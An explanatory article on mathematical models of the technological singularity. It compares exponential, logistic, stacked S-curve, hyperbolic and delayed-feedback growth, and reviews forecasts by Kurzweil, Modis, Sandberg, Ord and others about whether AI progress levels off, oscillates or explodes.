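# Does exponential progress end in a plateau, an oscillation or an explosion? Mathematical models of the technological singularity

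## Feedback, growth curves and the claim that exponentials end in a wave or an explosion

The technological singularity is a predicted event in which technology, especially artificial intelligence, improves so quickly that it transforms human life within a short time. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, where he predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045. The computing power that a dollar buys had grown exponentially for decades. Kurzweil expected this growth to continue and used it to estimate when machine intelligence would far exceed all human intelligence combined.

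In 2007 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly reported a remark by the engineer Saul Griffith that most of the curves people call exponential are really sigmoidal (S-shaped, levelling off at a ceiling) or even sinusoidal (rising and falling like a wave), and that Kurzweil is therefore probably wrong. The Guardian repeated the remark, and people still make the objection, now mostly about AI. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, opens with the slogan "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids". The essayist calls this an annoying talking point but accepts that it is true, and disputes only that it can be used to predict when growth will slow.

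### Feedback and the exponential

Feedback occurs when a change in a quantity goes on to affect that same quantity. Positive feedback reinforces the original change, as when savings earn interest and the larger savings then earn more interest. "Positive" does not mean good here, since a bank run is also positive feedback. Negative feedback counteracts the original change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. In forecasts about AI, the feedback is positive because better AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, who then produce better AI.

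*Feedback Loops*, an online reference entry on system dynamics (the study of how such loops behave over time), describes the curves that different loops produce. Alone, a positive loop produces exponential growth or collapse, and a negative loop brings the quantity to a steady target. A positive loop combined with a limit produces an S-curve. Two negative loops acting with a delay produce oscillation.

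To get from a loop to a curve one needs a differential equation, a rule that gives the rate of change of a quantity from its present value. The simplest one for growth is

dA/dt = kA.

A, or A(t), is the quantity being modeled at time t, such as a bank balance, computing power per dollar or some measure of what AI can do. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A is changing, and k is a fixed number. So the speed of growth is k times the current amount.

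Suppose A starts at 100 and k is 0.07 per year. A initially grows by 7 units a year. After ten years it is about 201 and growing by 14 units a year, and after thirty years it is about 817 and growing by 57 units a year. The speed has risen eightfold, but the percentage rate is still 7 percent a year. The general solution is A(t) = A(0)e^(kt), where e is 2.718..., and A doubles every 0.693/k years, here a little under ten. Growth is exponential when this doubling time stays constant. Exponential growth can therefore be very slow, although in ordinary speech the word often just means "very fast".

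In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton CITP, the computer scientist and singularity sceptic Ed Felten makes this point with a bank account. A deposit earning 1% interest doubles in about 70 years, an economy growing at 3% doubles in about 23, and nobody finds either strange. Felten finds computers remarkable for how fast they improve. By the rule of thumb known as Moore's law, their speed and capacity double every 18 months, which over fifty years comes to 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

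An exponential also has no special point at which it takes off. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, used the early internet to explain why its growth can still seem sudden. When the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million to 20, 40 and 80 million, and everyone noticed. On a logarithmic plot, where equal steps upwards represent multiplication by the same factor, the two stretches are straight lines with the same slope. People noticed the later doublings because each one mattered more to the rest of society.

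Positive feedback leads to dA/dt = kA only if doubling A exactly doubles the speed of growth. In the research loop, this would mean that AI twice as capable improves twice as fast in absolute terms, which a feedback loop does not guarantee. If doubling A less than doubles the speed, growth is slower than exponential. If every doubling multiplies the speed by the same factor, and that factor is larger than two, the curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The following table compares the hyperbola with the exponential and the two shapes in Griffith's remark.

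| Curve | Shape on an ordinary graph | Percentage growth rate | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Gets steadily steeper | Constant | Passes every level sooner or later, but is finite at every date |
| Logistic (S-curve) | Steepens, then bends over and flattens | Falls towards zero | Settles at a ceiling, K |
| Oscillating | Rises, peaks, falls and rises again | Alternates between positive and negative | The swings die out, persist or widen |
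| Hyperbolic | Nearly flat for a long time, then nearly vertical | Rises without limit | Reaches infinity at a finite date, t* |

Over a short enough stretch of rising data all four can look much the same, especially when the measurements are noisy.

### What people mean by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well defined, usually because it becomes infinite. Writers on technology use the word in several other senses. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine, with three major groupings: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and a horizon of prediction. Sandberg complains that the name has led people to assume that the forecast must involve a mathematical infinity, and therefore to dismiss it as unphysical.

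The oldest sense of "singularity" is accelerating change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" also describes accelerating change. As Sandberg reports it, the law contains two feedback loops. In the first, people use the more capable methods from one stage of progress to create the next, which makes progress exponential. In the second, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such growth is faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. The looser uses of the word in 2026 mostly refer to accelerating change too. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now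 in the singularity", he was describing a moment on what he called one crazy exponential, with no single tipping point.

The intelligence explosion has a more definite mechanism. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. He gave no equation for this feedback loop and did not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would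 take, which together determine which curve in the table the loop would follow.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) adopted Good's mechanism but emphasized what people can know in advance. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to find the future opaque, because their most diligent extrapolations ended in something they could not describe. His version required greater-than-human intelligence; without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also called the change an "exponential runaway", which fits awkwardly with the table above, since an exponential has a constant doubling time and outpaces only slower processes.

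Kurzweil also settled on the horizon when the writer Kevin Kelly criticised him in 2006. He replied that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. Because density there is very large but finite, he said, discussions of infinity are "not relevant". He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He also rejected the blogger Kevin Drum's extrapolation from one of Kurzweil's charts, which plotted the gaps between major steps in biological and technological evolution on two logarithmic axes. Kurzweil denied that anyone can validly extend a straight line on such a plot into the future.

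The last sense of "singularity" on Sandberg's list is a mathematical infinity, in which progress becomes infinitely fast or infinitely great at a finite date. He remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Felten explains that it would require growth faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this in machine intelligence, and added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment under Felten's post that world population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%, which is super-exponential growth over a long stretch of history. Christiano did not expect such a rise to go on forever either, but he asked whether there is still room to reach growth of 10% or 100% a year, which he thought most people would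 count as a singularity.

Sandberg also lists a use of "singularity" that is relevant to Griffith's remark. Some writers use the word for the inflexion point of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. They can agree that technology will level off and still expect a singularity, meaning a brief passage from a primitive state to a technologically mature one.

### The critique, step by step

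Griffith's remark leaves most of its reasoning unspoken. Written out in full, and aimed at AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI progress grows by positive feedback: better AI makes further improvement come faster.
2. Nothing real grows without limit.
3. The true equation must therefore contain a damping term, a part that is negligible at first and later slows or reverses growth, and the curve ends in a plateau or a wave.
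4. Without a damping term the curve diverges, which no real quantity can do.
5. So nobody is justified in forecasting a singularity with a date attached.

In the middle steps of the argument, the forecaster must choose whether to include damping in the model. The curve bends if damping is included and reaches physically impossible values if it is left out. The critic concludes that the predicted date is useless in either case. Defenders of the singularity also insist on the first premise, so the dispute is about the remaining steps.

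Sandberg gives an argument for the claim that nothing real grows without limit, and it applies even to a civilisation that settles other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. An exponential eventually overtakes any cube, so growth that consumes matter and energy must slow to the pace at which new space comes within reach. Physics also limits stored information, but the limit is very high, of the order of 10^43 bits for a kilogram of matter in a region about a metre in radius. Sandberg finds it less obvious that knowledge, culture or value has a ceiling, or that their growth depends strongly on resources. The claim is therefore best supported for things like energy use and computer hardware, and more open to argument for the quality of ideas.

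Theodore Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues for a stronger version, that every exponential representing a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve. He puts the upper bound of the "knee", the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, at about 13% of the way to the ceiling. If he is right, a process that has just started to look explosive has a ceiling at least seven or eight times its present level. Kurzweil accepts part of this. He wrote to Kelly that, even on a plot with a linear time axis, one may extend an exponential only after making sure that the technologies behind it "will not saturate". He expects each particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, to reach its limits and a new method to take over.

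Vinge described both of the endings in step 3. In 1993 he described a plateau. If no singularity was coming, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the result would look like both a golden age and an end of progress. In a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2007) summarised, he considered several futures without a singularity and judged "The Wheel of Time" the most probable. In it, catastrophes and recoveries of various sizes follow one another, and the heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost tools. This is an irregular wave whose downswings come from disasters. A strict sinusoid would need some mechanism that returned progress to its peak at regular intervals.

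The fourth step depends on the word "diverges" and its popular equivalent, "explodes". People use both words in three senses. One is growth without bound. In this sense dA/dt = kA already explodes, because A eventually passes any given level, although it is finite at every date.

It can also mean infinity at a finite date. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book, reads Kurzweil this way to show that his reasoning becomes absurd when taken literally. In Bess's example, the rate of progress doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... = 28 years. Toby Ord's 2026 paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a class of growth between this and an exponential, which he considers neglected. It is faster than exponential but has no vertical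 asymptote, so it stays finite at every date.

In everyday use, "explosion" means a physical breakdown. In a nuclear bomb, the chain reaction grows exponentially until it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart, and nothing ever becomes infinite. A curve that goes to infinity can still be informative about such an event. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who describe singularities as mathematical idealisations that do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

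## Saturation: growth that levels off

Rabbits in a fenced field multiply at a steady percentage rate while grass is plentiful. As they crowd one another, the rate falls, and eventually their population settles at the number the field can feed. Critics who say that every exponential becomes a sigmoid expect technological growth to level off in the same way.

### The logistic equation

Start with exponential growth, dA/dt = kA, and subtract a damping term that grows faster than kA does. The usual choice is kA²/K, where K is a fixed number. This gives the logistic equation:

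dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K).

When A is 1% of K, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost exponential. When A reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops, so K is the ceiling. In the rabbit example, kA describes breeding and the bracket is the share of the field's capacity still free.

The quickest way to solve the equation is to look at the growth achieved divided by the growth remaining, R = A/(K − A). Substituting this into the equation gives dR/dt = kR, so R is exponential for all time even though A isn't. Converting back to A gives

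A(t) = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here t₀ is the date at which R equals 1, so A is half of K. A grows fastest at this midpoint of the S, by kK/4 units a year, but its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half of k. The curve then flattens as gradually as it steepened, getting arbitrarily close to K without reaching it.

### How late the damping shows

Long before the midpoint, the logistic curve is almost identical to the exponential Ke^(k(t − t₀)). When the exponential is at 1% of K, the logistic is about 1% below it. At 10% of K the gap is about 9%, and when the exponential reaches K the logistic is half as high. The table uses the 7% growth rate from the earlier example and two ceilings that differ by a factor of ten, with years rounded.

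| Year | Exponential | Logistic with K = 10,000 | Logistic with K = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 33 | 1,000 | 909 | 990 |
| 66 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,091 |
| 99 | 100,000 | 9,091 | 50,000 |

For more than twenty years, the gap between any two of these curves is smaller than a 5% measurement error. The curves are even harder to tell apart for a forecaster who doesn't know k in advance, because a slightly lower k can account for most of the gap. At year 0, the curve with the lower ceiling is growing at 6.93% a year instead of 7%.

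Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that uncertainty about the curve's form is a bigger problem than noise. A logistic curve has three unknowns (k, K and t₀), so three perfect measurements would determine it, but nobody knows that the real process is logistic. The bracket 1 − A/K is only one possible form of damping, and forecasters have to infer the true form from data that damping has barely begun to affect.

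Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the general case as dA/dt = kH(A)A, where H falls from 1 when A is near zero to 0 at the ceiling. In one of their examples, H stays at exactly 1 until A is halfway to the ceiling, then falls in a straight line. Growth is exponential up to the halfway point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from that stretch would fit any higher ceiling equally well. Something similar can easily happen when enthusiasts are the first to adopt a new technology. If the cautious majority behaves differently, data on the enthusiasts don't show where adoption will stop.

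Forecasters have a poor record of predicting when and where growth will level off. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, as did the number of papers predicting an imminent peak. In July 2020 a team using a logistic model predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide; by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Such fits usually put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level, according to Sandberg and colleagues, who therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to think that damping sets in quickly. Information from outside the curve helps more, such as the fact that a disease can't infect more people than there are.

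The third step of the critique, that the true equation contains a damping term, can therefore be correct without showing when growth will slow. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, raises much the same difficulty about S-curves fitted to AI progress. Kurzweil faces it too, because if damping can be invisible until late, a long and smooth exponential is only weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

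### Modis's case for a nearby ceiling

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks we can estimate roughly how near the ceiling is. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from what he considers a natural law: the rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already accomplished and the growth remaining. This is the logistic equation in words, and it is his reason for treating every exponential as an unfinished S-curve.

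Since an exponential has no knee, he takes Kurzweil's "knee" to mean the time when growth begins to affect society seriously. He sets its upper limit at 13% of the ceiling, where the exponential is 15% above the logistic and nobody could still confuse the two. He bases the lower limit on what he calls infant mortality. He argues that a process that has completed less than 10% of its final growth can't matter much to society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height may still be eaten by a rabbit.

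The knee is slightly lower in some of his examples. Cumulative US oil production fits an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, and Modis places its knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses used for personal transport. The total was then 7% of his fitted ceiling. He gets 8% for world population and about 12.5% for the number of transistors on a chip. He concludes from these figures that a process at its knee can still grow by a factor of 7 to 14, or about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

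The 13% comes from the formula. Every logistic curve, whatever its ceiling, falls behind its exponential by that margin at that point. Computing has a sevenfold increase left only if it has already reached that point, and Modis relies on its social impact to establish this. Chips are a counterexample to that inference. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted curves to the number of transistors per square millimetre and found that the plateau of the 1980s was about 3,500 times lower than the one that followed 2008. Personal computers built on those earlier chips had already changed office work, when density was about 0.03% of the later level.

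Modis's population figures also illustrate the identification problem. The curve he fits to modern data levels off at roughly 9 billion people. When he fits the whole period since the time of Christ, the ceiling is 1,750 billion, reached around the year 2700, give or take 75%. He doesn't dismiss the larger figure and cites a calculation that the Earth could support about a thousand billion people.

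The rest of his case consists of trends that he thought were already bending:

- US gross domestic product, adjusted for inflation, fitted a logistic curve about three times better than an exponential by his measure of error. He expected its growth rate to fall progressively from 2013.
- He expected at most another eightfold increase in transistors per chip, with a ceiling by the late 2020s.
- Windows XP had the longest life of any Microsoft operating system, and its successors were lasting only a little over half as long. He took this as a sign that the technology was 69 to 80% exhausted and would also reach its end in the late 2020s.
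- Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. In the rest of the world it would go from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years.

Modis adds that society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it. US road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the 1920s on, while the number of cars multiplied. In his best forecast, made from data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of US deaths, when others were predicting catastrophe. Its share did level off there by 1995 and then declined.

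### What happened to the forecasts

The internet forecast failed. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, puts internet use at 74% of the world's population and 94% in high-income countries. In Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States, it is between 88 and 93%. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union were online, about 70% of people elsewhere would have to be online to reach the global figure, which is more than double Modis's ceiling.

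Modis did not expect the 33% ceiling to last forever. He wrote that China, India and Africa would eventually add many users, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Internet use does follow an S-curve, since it can't pass 100%, and rich countries are now close to that. Modis got the shape right but set the ceiling too low, which is the usual error with early fits.

His forecast about milestones is more ambitious. He collected lists of the great turning points since the big bang and merged them into 28 milestones, the last being the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a larger change. He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone, an exponential and the bell-shaped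 curve that describes the speed of logistic growth.

With the exponential, the next milestone was due in 2009 and the one after that in 2015. The gaps then shrank so fast that change would have become infinite by about 2023. The curve can reach infinity at a finite date because it is exponential in the number of milestones, not in time. With the bell curve, the same two milestones were due much later, in 2033 and 2078.

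Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, counts artificial intelligence, together with big data and social media, as the next milestone and dates it to 2023. That is fourteen years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the logistic one. The logistic forecast did better, particularly because change did not become infinite. But this is a loose test, because Modis chose the new milestone and its date himself. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the following milestone in 2050–2052, almost three decades earlier than he had previously forecast.

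Modis concluded in 2026 that the complexity of society is near its peak and that major innovations will soon add less and less. The data can't yet show this. By his own formula, nobody can calculate how much change AI brings until the next milestone arrives, so he extrapolated AI's place on the curve from the thirteen human milestones before it. The gaps between his last four milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, which is not a slowdown. In his 2012 fit, the curve peaked in the mid-1990s, next to the latest milestone he then had. In the new fit, it peaks between the internet and AI. Modis had put AI at the start of the decline in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, but the 2026 paper puts it at the highest point. Sandberg and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which the peak keeps appearing beside the newest data.

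### Stacking one S-curve on another

Kurzweil replies that he expects new methods to replace exhausted ones. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats Moore's law, which it expects to end by 2019, as one in a series of S-curves and argues that the series adds up to one long exponential. By his count, computing had already gone through five such methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In an online exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil argued that the pressure to find a new method increases as the limits of the current one come into sight. When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still keep the vacuum, they turned to transistors.

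His evidence is a plot of 49 calculating machines by speed per thousand dollars. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and about one year by 2001. To explain this, he proposed a small model in which V is computing power per dollar and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, both grow exponentially. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, and this second feedback loop of his law makes growth faster than exponential.

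This model has no S-curves, no ceiling and no term for a switch between methods. Kurzweil instead assumes, based on the historical record, that each switch succeeds. Spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

The historical record supports him to a degree. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites consistent evidence that the performance of individual technologies improves exponentially over the long term. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genetics and computing, describes the decades of growth in chips and hard drives as many S-curves laid on top of one another. Burg and Ausubel tested this on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold each year from 1959 to 2013. Six logistic waves fitted the data better than a version of Moore's law with a single change of pace, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. In a typical wave, density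 rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

Those flat years bear on a claim Modis made in 2011. He granted that a new S-curve can start where an old one ends, but insisted that slow periods separate them and give society time to adjust. He later predicted a lull of about twenty years for microchips. Burg and Ausubel found much shorter lulls, which a forecaster looking at the whole half-century could ignore.

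The stack can sustain exponential growth only if new methods keep raising the ceiling K exponentially, however strong the feedback is. Suppose K rises exponentially at a rate g. If g is lower than k, A settles at a fixed fraction of K and also grows at g. If g is higher than k, the damping fades away and A grows at k. Long-run growth is therefore no faster than the slower of the two rates.

For separate waves this means that each new technology must multiply the old ceiling by about the same factor, and must arrive after about the same interval. Several things can go wrong:

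- If each wave adds the same amount instead of the same multiple, the stack rises in a straight line.
- If the first wave brings a factor of 10, the next the square root of 10, the next the fourth root and so on, the total never exceeds 100 times the starting level, however many inventions follow.
- If every wave is tenfold but takes twice as long as the one before, growth has no ceiling, but it follows roughly the 3.3rd power of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes it.

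Chips met the condition fairly well. In Burg and Ausubel's fit, each wave's ceiling was 8 to 22 times the previous one, and the midpoints were 6 to 11 years apart. But they also report that miniaturization has slowed substantially since 2000, and their two-stage exponential doubles every 17 months before 1973 and every 33 months afterwards. Kurzweil's doubling times were getting shorter, but he measured speed per dollar, which also improves with better chip design.

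Even a successful stack of S-curves must have a limit, because a new method can use matter and energy more efficiently but still draws on the same supply as the old one. Modis argues that the stack as a whole traces a larger S-curve, and that product lifetimes shorten as this larger curve approaches its limit. He says a worker who loads computers onto trucks could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted if the names on the boxes changed three times as often as before. Kurzweil would interpret the same faster turnover as a sign of acceleration.

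Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, and expects this limit to become an issue within a couple of centuries. But he rejects the comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space, because he thinks better tools and human ingenuity keep making room for technology to grow. The forum post *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* takes a similar position from the critics' side. It argues that the supply of new S-curves must run out one day, but that all growth so far may look like a flat line beside what is still possible.

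### Which ceiling, and how high?

Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates several ceilings that could stop AI from improving:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Resources.** The best possible algorithms on the best possible hardware would still have only one star's energy to work with for a long time.
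- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power compared with some other design.
- **Data.** Some skills may depend on information that nobody has recorded, such as knowledge that people can't put into words.
- **The starting system.** Progress may stall before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI that began the process.

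The lowest limit stops growth first, but people can get past some limits. A new kind of chip removes the limit of silicon but leaves the limit on energy. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached perfect rationality. It might end well short of that, and different explosions might end at different levels. He also points out that a limit can apply to the speed of growth instead of the level it reaches. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth that was faster than exponential may slow to exponential.

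None of this determines how high the lowest ceiling is. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, attempts an estimate. It uses "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for gains from better software. For software, it compares the roughly 10^24 operations in a human lifetime of learning with the 10^29 it assumed for training a then-hypothetical GPT-6. If a GPT-6 operation were as useful as a brain's, this would leave a factor of 10^5. It adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because brains learn from poor data and evolved under biological constraints, for a midpoint of about 12. Better chips could add about 6 more before reaching a thermodynamic limit on ordinary computing. Building more chips could add 5 with solar power collected on Earth, or 14 with the sun's entire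 output.

The software figure depends heavily on the comparison with the brain, and an increase in effective compute need not bring a proportional increase in intelligence. Forethought also notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do. Still, its estimate for software alone is a factor of a trillion, compared with Modis's 7 to 14. Both accept that growth must level off. At one doubling a year, exponential growth would reach a ceiling of ten times the present level in a little over three years, and a ceiling of a trillion times that level in about forty.

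## Oscillation: growth that overshoots and swings back

In the logistic equation, the factor 1 − A/K depends on the current value of A, so the rabbit population's growth slows as the fenced field fills up and stops when it is full. Real animal populations often pass the limit, crash and start growing again, which is roughly what Griffith meant by a sinusoidal curve.

### Why a single equation can't oscillate

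In an equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), the rate of change depends only on the present value of A, so A cannot oscillate. If A rose through 50 on Monday and fell through 50 on Friday, f(50) would have to be both positive and negative, but it is a single number. A can therefore only keep rising, keep falling or come to rest. In *Lecture 10*, a set of physics notes from MIT, Williams (2017) proves a version of this near an equilibrium, where a small displacement can only grow exponentially, shrink exponentially or stay as it is.

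The argument covers every choice of f, including the exponential, the logistic and the hyperbola. Adding a damping term to dA/dt = kA therefore produces a plateau, however strong the damping is. To oscillate, the model needs a second variable with its own equation (such as the amount of grass in the field), a response to A's past value instead of its present one, or an outside influence such as the seasons, which could make f(50) positive in spring and negative in autumn.

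Growth in separate steps has a hidden delay, because nothing can respond until the next step. Liz (2014) points out in *Delayed Logistic Population Models Revisited* that the year-by-year version of the logistic equation can settle, oscillate or fluctuate chaotically, depending on the growth rate, although the continuous version can't oscillate.

### What linear feedback can do

The simplest equation that can produce either runaway growth or a wave is

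d²x/dt² = ax.

In the equation d²x/dt² = a·x, x is the distance of some quantity from a reference level, and d²x/dt² is its acceleration, the rate at which its speed changes. If a is positive, the acceleration points away from the reference level. The solution is a mixture of e^(√a·t) and e^(−√a·t), and the growing part eventually dominates unless the starting values cancel it exactly. If a is negative, the acceleration points back towards the reference level, as with a weight on a spring. The weight is still moving when it reaches that level, so it overshoots, slows down and returns. In this case x follows a sinusoid with a period of 2π/√(−a).

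The sign of a can depend on the balance between two kinds of influence. Williams uses two quantities, whose displacements X and Y follow

dX/dt = βX + αY and dY/dt = −αX − βY.

Each quantity affects itself with strength β and the other with strength α. Combining the equations gives d²X/dt² = (β² − α²)X. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.4 per year, X eventually grows at 30% a year. Raising α to 0.6 makes X oscillate with a period of about 19 years.

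If the acceleration also depends on the speed, the waves can grow or die out. Larger linear systems combine exponential growth or decay, waves, and waves whose size changes exponentially, in special cases multiplied by a power of t. None of them reaches infinity at a finite date. A linear system's speed is never more than a fixed multiple of its size, so it can't outgrow an exponential whose rate is that multiple. *One dimensional dynamical systems*, course notes from UC Santa Cruz, states that whether a solution survives for all time depends on how fast the right-hand side of the equation grows, not on how smooth it is.

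"Sinusoid or explosion" therefore describes the outcomes of linear feedback only if "explosion" means ordinary exponential growth. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date requires nonlinear feedback.

Positive feedback can also produce waves without any opposing force, but only from precisely balanced starting values. Ashford (1995), in *Unexpected Behaviors in Higher-Order Positive Feedback Loops*, simulated rings of quantities in which each one speeds up the next. Three quantities that started at 1, −1 and 0 oscillated and died away. When Ashford changed a starting value by a thousandth, exponential growth took over. Four quantities could oscillate indefinitely, again only from balanced values. Balance requires some of the values to be negative. If every quantity starts above zero, they all rise forever, so a ring of chips, software and researchers could not produce such a wave.

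### A late response to the limit

In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson put a delay into the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(t)(1 − A(t − τ)/K).

The only change is that the bracket contains the value A had a time τ earlier. *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) gives Hutchinson's reason for the delay, which came from the water flea *Daphnia*. The size of a brood depends on the food available while the eggs are forming, but the young of other water fleas may have eaten that food by the time the eggs hatch.

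When A reaches K, the bracket still contains a smaller, earlier value, so A keeps growing. It stops exactly τ later, when the delayed value has also reached K. On the way down, A keeps falling until τ after it has passed K. The equation still has only one variable, but the argument about Monday and Friday no longer applies, because whether A rises or falls now depends on its past as well as its present value.

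What happens next depends on kτ, the growth rate multiplied by the delay:

- **kτ up to 1/e (about 0.37).** A can approach K smoothly, without overshooting.
- **kτ between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57).** A overshoots, and the swings die out.
- **kτ above π/2.** The swings settle into a permanent cycle.

Both thresholds can be derived from small displacements x = A − K, which approximately follow dx/dt = −kx(t − τ). For a smooth approach, x must shrink like e^(−st) for some positive rate s. Substituting this into the equation gives k = se^(−sτ). The right-hand side is largest at s = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ), so no such s exists if kτ is more than 1/e. A wave of constant size, x = cos(kt), changes at a rate of −k times its value a quarter of a period earlier. It therefore satisfies the equation if τ is a quarter of the period, which gives kτ = π/2 and a cycle lasting four delays. Bertram derives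 the same two thresholds for the general case in *Delay-Differential Equations*.

This calculation applies only near K. The mathematician Edward Wright proved in 1955 that A settles at K from any positive starting history if kτ is at most 3/2, and conjectured that the same holds up to π/2. *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* still listed the conjecture as open. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) proved the remaining cases. When kτ is above π/2, A stays bounded, and Liz notes that it always ends up at an equilibrium or in a regular cycle, never in chaos.

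The next table uses the earlier example of a quantity that starts at 100, grows at 7% a year and has a ceiling of 10,000. The values are rounded from a numerical solution.

| Delay τ | kτ | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.35 | Rises to 10,000 without passing it |
| 15 years | 1.05 | Peaks near 13,000 around year 89, then settles at 10,000 in shrinking swings |
| 25 years | 1.75 | Peaks near 23,000 around year 94, falls to about 2,000 by year 138, peaks again near 22,000 around year 199 and goes on cycling |

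The three curves are close together before year 60, so a forecaster who saw only those years would have as much trouble predicting the crash as predicting the ceiling.

Hendriks and Mulder (2009), in *Delayed Logistic and Rosenzweig-MacArthur Models with Allometric Parameter Setting Estimate Population Cycles*, compared this equation and a two-species model with cycles in real animals. Permanent cycles in Hutchinson's equation last 4 to 5.4 times the delay for kτ up to 2.5. The cycles of predators from insects to mammals averaged 4 to 5 years regardless of body size, which would fit a delay of one year. Observed periods were generally within a factor of about two of the predictions. This is reasonable support for the general mechanism, but the match is too loose to rule out others.

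An experiment on sheep blowflies shows that a model can reproduce a population cycle while misrepresenting its cause. The entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept the flies for nearly two years and saw their numbers cycle every 35 to 40 days. Hutchinson's equation produces a 40-day cycle with a delay of about 9 days, but Ruan reports that the actual delay is about 15 days. In 1980, other researchers obtained the correct delay with a different equation, in which the delay is the time an egg takes to become an adult.

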